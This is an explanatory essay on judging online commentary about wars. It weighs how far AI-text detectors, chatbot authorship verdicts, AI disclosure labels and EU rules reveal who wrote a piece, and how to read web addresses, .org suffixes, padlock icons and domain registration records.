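A closed model can still be unreliable, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model from Google, called about 18% of the fully human documents AI-written, while Carbon, a larger related model, made almost no such mistakes. Someone who pastes an op-ed into a free chatbot may well be using a small model, so they can't assume the large model's error rate applies.

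The study also has conflicts of interest. Bradley Emi, a co-author, works for Pangram Labs, which gave the team free credits, and Jenna Russell, a lead author, also co-wrote the Pangram 4 report. Another co-author works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. However, the main finding does little to promote Pangram, since GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well at $27 per 1,000 documents as Pangram did at $376.

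The study has a more serious weakness in its test on recent news, the part most relevant to readers of war commentary. Many of the public datasets could have been in the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues also collected 1,000 news articles published after every model in the comparison was released. They had to treat Pangram's labels as correct. The chatbots agreed with Pangram on 93 to 98% of the articles and flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those it had labelled human. Some of those flags may have been correct, and a human article that both Pangram and a chatbot labelled as AI would not count as a mistake. The false positive rate on current news is therefore uncertain and could be far from 0.01%.

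### From an error rate to a single flag

Suppose that an editor receives 1,000 op-eds and that an AI wrote 100 of them. A reader who is right 59% of the time on both kinds flags 59 of the AI pieces. He also flags 41% of the 900 human ones, which is 369 people. Of his 428 flags, only 14% are right. A detector that catches 97% of AI text does much better, but how much better depends almost entirely on its false positive rate:

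| Who judges | AI pieces flagged | Human pieces flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, right 59% of the time | 59 | 369 | 14% |
| Detector, 5% false positives | 97 | 45 | 68% |
| Detector, 1% false positives | 97 | 9 | 92% |
| Detector, 0.01% false positives | 97 | 0.09 | 99.9% |

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is simple when stated in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

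The ratio in brackets is the cue validity of a flag. Before a flag, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The reader's flag has a validity of 59 ÷ 41, or 1.4, so it raises the odds only to 1.4 to 9. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector's flag has a validity of 19.4, so it raises the odds to 19.4 to 9, which is the 68% in the table.

The share of op-eds that are AI-written matters just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 op-eds were AI-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10 AI pieces and 10 human ones, so half its flags would be wrong. With a 0.01% rate, about 99% of its flags would still be right. A flag from a detector that catches 97% of AI text can therefore be anything from a decent hint to near proof, depending on its false positive rate, which nobody has measured well on this year's op-eds.

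Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives if they make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran the open version of Pangram and a version of Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages published before capable language models existed. Both tools flagged 5,278 pages, or 0.3%, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. The expected figure implies that at least one of these free tools, used alone, wrongly flagged more than 5% of the pages, a far worse rate than the commercial product's.

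### Writers who learned English later

Detectors got their bad reputation partly from research on people writing in a second language. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes a 2023 Stanford study that found many detectors consistently mistook these writers' English for a machine's. Much of this is probably due to methods that treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, since people with a limited vocabulary pick common, predictable words.

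That result mostly no longer holds for the best detectors. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram, which did not exist when the Stanford research was done, have found no false positives on non-native English. Desai and colleagues' collection included 657 essays by English learners. If all of those were in their false-positive test, Carbon wrongly flagged at most one and Pangram none. However, zero errors in 657 essays is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.5%. Pangram (2026) also listed fewer false positives on non-native writing among the improvements in a version from May, so the problem had not entirely disappeared before this year.

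School essays are a poor proxy for the Nairobi freelancer's writing. He may have written English professionally all his life, in a formal style that is rare in American training data, so a detector that treats learners fairly could still misclassify his work.

### Where detectors fail or lack good tests

Short posts are harder to classify. A word-probability detector averages over the words in a text, and the noise in that average shrinks with the square root of the length, so a 50-word post gives about four times as much noise as an 800-word op-ed. Classifiers also have less text to use. The large tests mostly leave out very short texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sorted its pages into length bands that began at 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. The error rates for op-eds therefore should not be applied to a Telegram post about a missile strike.

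In the largest test, Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English text from their false positive rates because they suspected that machine translation had contaminated some of it. The 0.01% figure therefore applies only to English, not to commentary in Arabic, Persian or Russian.

Translation complicates detection even when the result is in English. A Lebanese analyst may write a column in Arabic and have a model translate it. The ideas and the original prose are hers, but the model chose every English word. In its documentation, Pangram treats AI translations and reference lists as out of scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from PDFs, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). Think tank reports are often PDFs with pages of references, and commentary on foreign wars is often translated, so these limits affect much of what readers of geopolitics want to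 check.

Mixed text is hard to classify partly because people disagree on the correct label. The table has no score for Pangram on mixed text because Pangram defines AI editing more narrowly than Desai and colleagues do. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) compared detectors under rival definitions of "AI-generated". Even Pangram had a high false positive rate under some of them, especially those that do not depend on how the text was produced. The paper recommends building and testing detectors for a particular purpose, since a newspaper that bans all use of AI needs a different tool from one that only objects to fully generated columns.

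Middle verdicts are less reliable than extreme ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, so any sign of AI was almost certainly an error. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's error rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as AI. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels counted and the required confidence was lowered. If the retired officer in Lisbon runs her polished blockade analysis through a detector and gets "mixed", the label happens to be right, but on somebody else's article it is much weaker evidence of AI use than an "AI" label.

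Detectors can be less accurate on text from new models. GPTZero caught every GPT-4o article in the tests by Russell and colleagues but only 77% of those by o1-Pro, which OpenAI released while the experiments were under way. Pangram's May 2026 update was partly meant to catch more text from the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models. The general models seem to remain fairly accurate on newer text. On 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ends, their accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. But nobody can test a detector on an unreleased model, and a state could use one that never becomes public. Rewriting text to avoid detection also lowers accuracy.

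### The accusation against a prize-winning story

In one literary dispute, detectors and other evidence pointed to different conclusions. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, a regional winner of its short story prize, and the magazine Granta published it online. Two days later, the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted on X that it read like ChatGPT. Another user ran the story through the detector Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-generated, according to Pangram's *AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction*.

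Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had shown the story to the chatbot Claude and received the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The answer also listed a few passages that did not fit, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, and suggested that any human core was in those passages. Rausing wrote that the answer might reflect AI bias and that perhaps nobody would ever know. Granta kept the story on its website until the foundation reached a conclusion.

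ThePrint reports that the foundation had not used AI checkers during the judging, because it worried about giving unpublished work to AI without the writers' consent. It later reviewed the winners' drafts, time-stamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that they had not used AI. Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. Granta ended its partnership with the prize, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

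Many people mocked Granta for asking Claude. Desai and colleagues reply that it was "not naive, but just a few months early", and their figures on Claude's general ability support this. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Opus model when the dispute began, was right about the prose of 84% of their sample, against 92% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. But these figures don't show whether Claude was right about Nazir's story. Pangram, already a strong detector in May, gave the same verdict, which the foundation's review later contradicted.

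The same thing happened in the autumn, when Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged his whole story except for an excerpt from someone else's poem. According to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026), the organisers interviewed him, examined the metadata of his drafts, and let the award stand. They found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. The Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 earlier winning stories fully human.

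The Atlantic's arithmetic is sound. If the detector's false positive rate were 0.01%, the chance of any false flag among 26 winners would be about 0.3%. Two things weaken the argument. First, people have probably run many published stories through detectors since 2025, and only the flagged ones make the news. At that rate, 10,000 checks would produce about one false flag, and the writer would seem impossibly unlucky. Second, the 0.01% figure comes from tests on mostly ordinary essays, articles and reviews, and the rate may be higher for literary fiction by Caribbean or African writers. The chair of the Caine Prize has called the accusations racist, and NPR notes that all the writers accused this year were nonwhite. A fair test would need a large set of such fiction with known origins. Until one exists, drafts are better evidence than a detector score because they bear directly on how the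 writer produced the story.

### Naming the model or the person

Frontier models can sometimes identify which company's AI wrote a text, as well as whether an AI wrote it. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds, then asked other models to name the company behind each text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for more than 99% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other companies. It attributed most texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Kimi's makers had trained it on Claude's output. Even correctly identifying the AI company reveals little about who sponsored the text. The Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed were using ChatGPT, as do hundreds of millions of other people.

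The results for human authors are more surprising. Desai and colleagues gave models 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The names had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time and Opus 5.5 49% of the time, with no list of candidates and no web access. Fable 5.2 reached 76% on a subset of these reviews when given a public list of reviewers to choose from. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

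The models use both content and style to identify authors. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story in The New Yorker to Joyce Carol Oates, its output listed both her sentence fragments and her subject matter as evidence. Models succeed much less often with the topic alone. For 34 recent research papers, Opus 5.5 could name an author 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

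The model's accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing it has seen. Fable 5.2 was right about 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 recent posts in a forum, but only 2% of comments by users with none. It recognised every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, and 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. More thinking time helps when the model has slight familiarity with a writer's work, but does very little when it has none.

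Desai and colleagues did not test this on op-eds, but the pattern should carry over. A model might well recognise an unsigned piece by a famous columnist. It would probably fail to identify the Nairobi freelancer, and an invented author would have no earlier writing for it to recognise. A failure to name anyone is therefore not a sign that the author is fake. AI polishing also makes real authors harder to identify. Models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4% of the public peer reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated, so the Lisbon officer would be hard to identify even if she had published a lot.

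How far a model's confidence can be trusted depends on the model. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its confidence was at least 25%, and it rarely named the wrong person with high confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most confident model on average and one of the worst. Models can also imitate the people they recognise. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users from their usernames alone. For 45% of the accounts it knew best, it later attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real user. So if a piece matches a well-known analyst's style, she may have written it, or someone may have asked a model to imitate her.

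## Deciding what an AI verdict tells you

Even if a detector correctly labels a column about a blockade AI-written, that label alone is not a good reason to distrust the column. As of 2026, many honest, knowledgeable people publish AI-written commentary. Many readers would still stop reading, because they assume that people who publish such commentary are either deceiving their readers or don't know the subject. No detector can test that assumption, because it is about people.

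### AI text in American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as fully AI-generated or mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, and articles on conflict and war had one of the lower rates, at 4.3%.

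Russell and colleagues took 200 articles that Pangram had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven of the authors had disclosed using AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had no public policy.

Russell and colleagues also checked 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The share Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, and among pieces on conflict and war it grew about twelvefold year over year. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.71% of news articles in the same three papers. False alarms can't explain much of this, because Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. The exact level is less certain, because when the researchers ran GPTZero on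 1,000 of the news articles, its labels matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, probably because the two products treat mixed text differently. Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs is also a co-author of the study.

A smaller count from 2026 gives a higher share of AI writing. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest columns in the same three papers as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, a total of 16%. Some of the increase comes from counting only guest columns, since staff columnists almost never use AI. On the wider web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about one in four pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026.

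These shares limit how much an AI verdict can tell you about deception. If 16% of honest guest columns contain AI text, an AI flag has a cue validity of only 100 ÷ 16, or about 6, even if every deceptive column contains AI text too. If one unfamiliar column in a hundred comes from a hidden sponsor, an AI flag raises that chance from 1% to 6% at most. A verdict of "almost entirely AI" is stronger evidence, because only about 3% of the guest columns got one, and it could raise the chance to 24%. The true figures must be lower, since deceivers don't always use AI. The Burke Institute, for example, published copied articles that people had written.

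### Experts who write with AI

On the opinion pages, an AI flag is even weaker evidence that the writer doesn't know the subject. In the audit by Russell and colleagues, most of the 219 opinion writers with a flagged piece were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. A flag on a newspaper op-ed suggests that the author has a job other than writing, and that job is often why the paper wanted the piece.

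In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a Wall Street Journal op-ed attacking the Treasury Secretary's interventions in the bond market. Pangram scored it 100% AI. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) reports that he readily confirmed using AI, comparing it to using a calculator, and that people in finance mostly discussed what he had said about bonds. Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, replied that nobody could doubt the op-ed was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Gigot doesn't let his own staff use AI to draft columns, but he treats outside contributors differently because "they aren't professional writers" (Talking Biz News, *much ado about artificial intelligence*).

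People who write in a second language have another reason to use AI. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, grew up in Venezuela and published a Washington Post column that Pangram also scored 100% AI. He told Albergotti that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. His account is hard to reconcile with the score unless ChatGPT's edits changed most of the wording, and we can't tell from the score what happened.

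AI editing may improve how such writing reads. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with machine learning expertise rated research abstracts in three versions: the human original, the original edited by a small Llama model, and one that the model wrote from the full paper. They rated the edited versions best for clarity and trustworthiness and the fully generated ones worst. But the model was given a style guide that the original authors may not have used, which could explain some of the edited versions' higher ratings.

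Translation is another honest use of AI, and it triggers detectors less than one might expect. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. The translations got lower AI scores than the English versions, and most human-written articles were still labeled human. But the test didn't include translation into English, which the Lebanese analyst with a column in Arabic would need.

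Newspapers disagree about what to allow. The journalism site Nieman Lab contacted 24 American papers, and no editor who answered would accept an AI-written op-ed (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). The Washington Post makes guests confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software", which, taken literally, rules out a grammar checker. The Financial Times, which also bans AI in writing, added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann because AI had condensed his draft. Breaking such a rule is poor evidence that a writer is lying about who is speaking, since Hausmann's name was on the column.

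### Errors in AI-written news

A better reason for caution, whatever anyone's motives, is that articles labelled AI-generated seem more likely to contain made-up claims. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI articles and in 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates for events. Any of these could matter a great deal in commentary on a war.

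Those were fully generated articles from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such errors. The check also didn't cover mixed articles, so the 41% doesn't apply to a column that an expert wrote and a chatbot polished. The checkers found no made-up claims in 59 of the AI articles. I would look up the quotations and figures in a flagged article before dismissing it, which often takes only a few minutes.

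### Human prose from dishonest sources

Readers also make the reverse inference, that a piece that sounds human must come from someone honest. Newspaper op-eds have never supported this, because junior staff and public relations firms have long written them for famous people, as Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) points out. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, dislikes AI-written opinion but asks for openness about whoever does the writing, including ghostwriters. The Nairobi freelancer wrote his op-ed himself, but it too has a hidden sponsor.

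A detector can also label an article "human" when it comes from a site that relies on AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used Pangram to test 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had documented as AI-generated. Pangram labelled only 58 of them highly likely to be AI. Some of the other 47 may have been human-written or copied rather than missed by the detector. Even so, a reader who tested one of the 105 articles at random would have had a 45% chance of getting no clear AI verdict.

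A "human" verdict therefore changes the odds only a little. If half of all deceptive columns and 84% of honest ones are human-written, the verdict lowers the chance of a hidden sponsor from 1% to 0.6%.

### What happens when readers see an AI label

Experiments with labels show how much less readers trust a text when they are told AI wrote it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two such experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In one, participants rated 16 headlines, half true and half false, with human and ChatGPT versions of each. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, regardless of whether the headline was true or who had written it. A "false" label lowered them by 9.33 points.

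In the other experiment, the label "AI-generated" did not lower ratings when participants learned that AI had only improved the style or had written a first draft. It did lower them when participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and also when they got no explanation. So readers seem to take "AI-generated" to mean fully automated unless told otherwise, which is a poor description of a column like Schnell's.

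An AI label also lowered perceived accuracy in a better sample. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about a universal basic income to 3,861 British adults chosen at random from postal addresses. For half, the last line labeled the article as generated by ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and interest in the policy by 3.2%, but didn't change support for the policy.

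Trust in the sender of a message can fall much more. Molnar, in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, reports experiments in which over 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages such as an apology. Those who knew that AI had written the message called the sender lazy and insincere. Those who knew nothing about its origin were as favourable as those who believed a person had written it, and frequent AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else. If commentary works the same way, the Lisbon officer loses trust by admitting that a chatbot polished her analysis, while an influence operation that doesn't disclose its use of AI loses none.

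*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, with a margin of error of almost 2 points either way. Ratings of accuracy didn't differ significantly either, perhaps because the label called the model an expert.

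*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their opinions moved by 12.6 points when the chatbot had no AI label and by 13.1 when it had a prominent one. Opinions moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The label alone made no difference, partly because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, but learning the chatbot's aim roughly halved the effect.

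### Why trust can fall while persuasion doesn't

People can distrust a writer and still find the argument good, because a label doesn't change the reasons given. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may weaken AI messages especially little because those messages rely on evidence and logic, which readers find credible from anyone. Some studies reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but rating an argument is different from changing one's mind about the policy.

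Another explanation from Wang and colleagues is that support for a policy rests on settled political views, which one article rarely changes. That may be true of basic income, but it can't explain why the label made no difference in the other two experiments, where opinions moved by about 10 points.

Small effect sizes may explain some of the gap. If a label that lowers perceived accuracy by 4% also weakened persuasion by 4%, the 9.74-point shift would shrink by about 0.4 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

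None of this research tested reports from a war. Readers can judge an argument for letting colleges pay athletes without knowing who wrote it, but when they read that a missile hit a water treatment plant, they have only the source's word for it. I therefore expect distrust of the source to matter more for war reports. The headline experiment, which did use factual claims, found a small effect on belief.

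### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a war.

However, the exception to disclosure is wide, covering any text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that edits an AI-written op-ed would normally be exempt, and so, probably, would the Lisbon officer, who checks her own analysis and publishes it under her name. A front institute could name an editor and claim the exception too, and an influence operation that already hides its sponsor is unlikely to worry about omitting a label. A missing label is therefore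 weak evidence of who or what wrote a piece.

The EU's separate rules on political advertising are closer to what a reader of commentary needs, because they require advertisements to name their sponsors. In the chatbot experiment, too, it was information about the campaign's aims that changed how people responded.

### When an AI verdict is worth having

An AI verdict is most useful when it conflicts with something the publisher has claimed. Suppose an institute lists three analysts and posts 40 long reports a week. Three people can't research and write that much, so running a detector on 20 of the reports would help explain how the institute produces them. If the detector labels most of them human-written, the institute may be copying them from elsewhere, which you can check by pasting a few sentences into a search engine.

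In the audit by Russell and colleagues, a detector labeled every article by the apparent reporters at one newspaper, the Argonaut, as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues then searched for the staff and found no details about any of them. That made the finding much stronger than it would have been with the detector results alone.

A denial of AI use is also worth testing. If a newsletter says people write every word, one flagged article might be a mistake. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would flag two or more of ten human-written articles about once in 22,000 tries, provided its errors are unrelated. The errors may be related if one person with an unusual style wrote all ten. Drafts can help settle whether the flags are mistakes, as they did for the prize-winning stories.

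Eyewitness accounts need more care. A correspondent who describes the queue at a checkpoint is asking readers to believe that she was there, and a model could not have been. But she may have dictated her notes in Ukrainian and had a chatbot translate them into English, in which case the account is still her testimony. A finding that a model also supplied the details would be much more damaging. Detectors can be wrong about that too, so an editor should ask her for the original notes, or a photograph with its time and location data.

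## Reading the web address

Knowing who worded an article doesn't tell a reader who published it. The web address is better evidence of the publisher, because only one party at a time can hold a domain name such as lemonde.fr. But the reader has to look at the right part of the address, and most people in experiments looked at the wrong part. She also has to know the outlet's real address already, so she can't use this check on an institute she has never heard of.

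### The parts of an address

Suppose that an invented newspaper, the Northgate Ledger, publishes an article at this address:

`https://world.northgateledger.com/2026/12/blockade`

The part between the double slash and the next single slash identifies the site, and it is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost piece, .com, is the top-level domain. The next piece, northgateledger, is the name the newspaper registered, and the two together form the domain name, northgateledger.com. The leftmost piece, "world", is a subdomain, which usually marks a section of the site. The path comes after the single slash and leads to a particular page. The newspaper has to register and pay for the domain name, but it can create any subdomains and paths it likes.

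The order matters because of how a browser finds a site. As Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020) explain in *What is this URL's Destination?*, the browser first contacts the computers responsible for .com to find northgateledger, then contacts those responsible for northgateledger to find "world". Whoever holds a domain name therefore controls the words to its left. The owner of world-desk.info can put any newspaper's name in a subdomain.

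All the addresses in this table are invented, and the newspaper is sure to control only the one in the top row:

| Address | Domain name | What misleads the reader |
|---|---|---|
| world.northgateledger.com/blockade | northgateledger.com | Nothing |
| northgateledger.com.world-desk.info/blockade | world-desk.info | The newspaper's address is a subdomain |
| northgateledger.com-world.info/blockade | com-world.info | There is a hyphen where a slash would normally be |
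| northgateledger-world.com/blockade | northgateledger-world.com | An added word makes a different name |
| northgateledger.co/blockade | northgateledger.co | The top-level domain is different |
| northgatelegder.com/blockade | northgatelegder.com | Two letters have changed places |
| world-desk.info/northgateledger.com/blockade | world-desk.info | The newspaper's address is in the path |

A word added to a newspaper's web address is hard to judge, even for a careful reader. Real newspapers sometimes register extra names for supplements or foreign editions, so a reader can't tell from the address northgateledger-world.com whether the newspaper or a stranger registered it. An imitator can just as easily change the top-level domain, as the Russian operation known as Doppelganger did to imitate European news outlets.

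In some countries, people register names one level further down. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of google.co.uk, which has three parts because the public registers names under .co.uk. A reader who looked at just the last two parts, co.uk, would learn only that the name is British.

Some newer top-level domains are also file extensions. According to *Unpacking .zip* (2026), Google opened .zip and .mov to public registration in 2023, so "blockade-report.zip" in a message could be a compressed file or a website. This overlap dates back to the first top-level domains in 1984, since .com was also the extension for program files on early operating systems.

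A shortened link, such as one from bit.ly, shows only the name of the shortening service, so the reader has to open it to see the destination address. Checking that address is harder on a phone. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, cite research showing that popular addresses are 40 to 80 characters long, which is about as much as a phone's browser can display. A long enough subdomain can push the real domain name out of sight.

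### Who may register what

Most well-known top-level domains, including .com, .net and .info, are open to anyone who pays, but a few are restricted. The US government gives .gov names only to American public bodies, from federal departments to town councils. Accredited American colleges and universities can have .edu, and organisations that governments set up by treaty, such as NATO, can have .int. Britain reserves .gov.uk for government and .ac.uk mainly for universities and research bodies, and many other countries have similar domains.

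A closed suffix is strong evidence of what kind of body runs a site, as long as it comes at the end of the site's name. A page at state.gov belongs to the US State Department, but one at state.gov.briefing-room.com could belong to anybody. Albakry and colleagues mention a famous case in which whitehouse.gov led to the American president's official site and whitehouse.com to a pornographic one.

Country suffixes are weaker evidence of where a publisher is. Anyone in the world can register an address ending in Colombia's .co or Montenegro's .me. France's .fr is open only to those who live or have an office in the European Union or one of a few neighbouring countries, so a publisher in Riga can use it.

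### What .org shows

Anyone can get a .org name by filling in an online form and paying about $10 a year, as Sam Wineburg and Nadav Ziv of Stanford University wrote in Deseret News (2019). Craigslist, a huge commercial site for classified ads, has one. They cite a 2012 survey in which nearly half of Americans, and larger shares of people in France, Brazil and India, believed that an organisation had to meet "some criteria" before registering. The registry that runs .org had marketed it as a "domain of trust", and several universities, including Harvard, told their students that .org meant a non-profit group.

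Education Week (2023) describes students who visited the website of ILSI, a nutrition research institute with food industry backing, and took its .org address and tax-exempt status as signs of legitimacy. They also liked its reports and its international reach. Tax-exempt status, unlike a .org address, is a legal category, but an institute funded by companies can have it too. The misconception that .org signals legitimacy is common enough that a college course on evaluating websites, described in *Lateral reading* (2021), included instruction to correct it.

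The largest study is *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, which tested 3,446 American high school students. One task was to investigate co2science.org, a site whose stated purpose is to provide factual reports on climate science. The students could search anywhere on the web, but 96% never learned that the group behind the site had ties to the fossil fuel industry. Fewer than 2% of the answers earned the top rating, according to *Study*, the News Literacy Project's summary of the research. One student thought the page reliable because "it ends in .org as opposed to .com".

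University students did poorly too. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues report in *Educating for Misunderstanding* that a large majority of 263 students failed to identify satirical sites or sites that hide who runs them. More than nine in ten didn't realise that a public relations firm with restaurant industry funding had set up a site about the minimum wage.

The .org suffix did not cause all of these failures. The students saw one site with one address, so the test can't separate the effect of the suffix from that of the site's design and scientific tone. The reports on the study also don't give the number of students who mentioned the suffix. Many probably never looked at it and just accepted the site's description of itself. The NonProfit Times, in a reply defending the suffix, nevertheless wrote as if .org had confused the whole 96%.

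The NonProfit Times accepts that anyone can register a .org name but disputes that the suffix is meaningless. Wineburg and Ziv took a random sample of 100 organisations that the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, had listed as hate groups, and found that 49% had a .org address. If 80% of honest non-profit groups have one (an invented figure), the suffix's cue validity, the ratio of the two rates, is 80 ÷ 49, or about 1.6, so it would be some evidence that a group is honest.

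Readers of commentary need to tell real institutes from front institutes, which choose web addresses that make them look real. Wineburg and Ziv call .org the favourite suffix of corporate and political groups that pose as grassroots movements. They give the example of the Employment Policies Institute, which claims to sponsor nonpartisan research, although the head of a public relations firm for the restaurant industry founded and ran it. If fronts use .org as often as real institutes do, the suffix doesn't help readers tell them apart, though it may still show that the owner doesn't want the site to look commercial.

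### What the padlock certifies

For decades, browsers displayed a padlock beside the address to show that the connection was encrypted and that the site had a certificate for its domain name. An applicant for an ordinary certificate only has to prove control over the domain, for example by placing a code on the site for the issuer to check. Whoever registers northgateledger-world.com can get a certificate within minutes, from some issuers for free. The certificate will be accurate, but it confirms only that the site is northgateledger-world.com.

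The certificate still helps a reader who has checked the domain name. Without it, someone who controlled a café's wifi could show her a false page under the newspaper's real address. But nearly every site now has a certificate, whether or not its owner is honest, so the padlock is almost no evidence of honesty. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Google gave a similar reason for dropping the padlock, arguing that misunderstanding it was harmful because most phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) also use encrypted connections.

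In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American users of the company's Chrome browser and found that misunderstanding of the padlock icon was widespread. Only 11% took it to mean just a secure connection, while 74% thought it meant that the website itself was secure. Participants also saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock shown, 74% said they would probably order, compared with 50% without it. The purchase was imaginary and the survey asked about security, so the padlock may matter less to people who are simply browsing. RTÉ reports other research in which some participants thought the padlock meant a website was "genuine". Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in September 2023.

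A more expensive kind of certificate ties a domain name to a legal entity after the issuer checks the entity's papers. Browsers used to show the company's name next to the address, but this didn't reliably tell readers who was behind a site, because company names aren't unique. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who founded a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different American state from the well-known payments firm and got a certificate in that name. Another researcher got one for a company called "Identity Verified". Even a legitimate certificate can confuse people, because the legal name may be unfamiliar. For example, the certificate for the personal finance site mint.com named Intuit Inc.

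People hardly used the company name anyway. For two weeks in January 2019, Thompson and colleagues hid it from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of people in each group. They found no significant difference in how long people stayed on pages or how often they submitted forms or downloaded files. The sites in this test were genuine, so nobody had a reason to be suspicious. The same researchers also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a bank or payment login page. Some saw the wrong country, such as Russia, beside the company's name. In each version, at most 8% of those who explained their feelings about the page mentioned that the country looked strange.

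### Registration records and archived copies

Every domain name has a registration record that anyone can look up for free. It used to give the owner's name, postal address and phone number, unless the owner paid for a privacy service. Since European data protection law changed in May 2018, the companies that sell domain names have hidden most of these details. In January 2025 a system called RDAP officially replaced the older WHOIS lookup for names such as .com and .org, but owners' details are mostly missing there too. Some national registries publish more. France's, for instance, hides private individuals' details but generally names companies.

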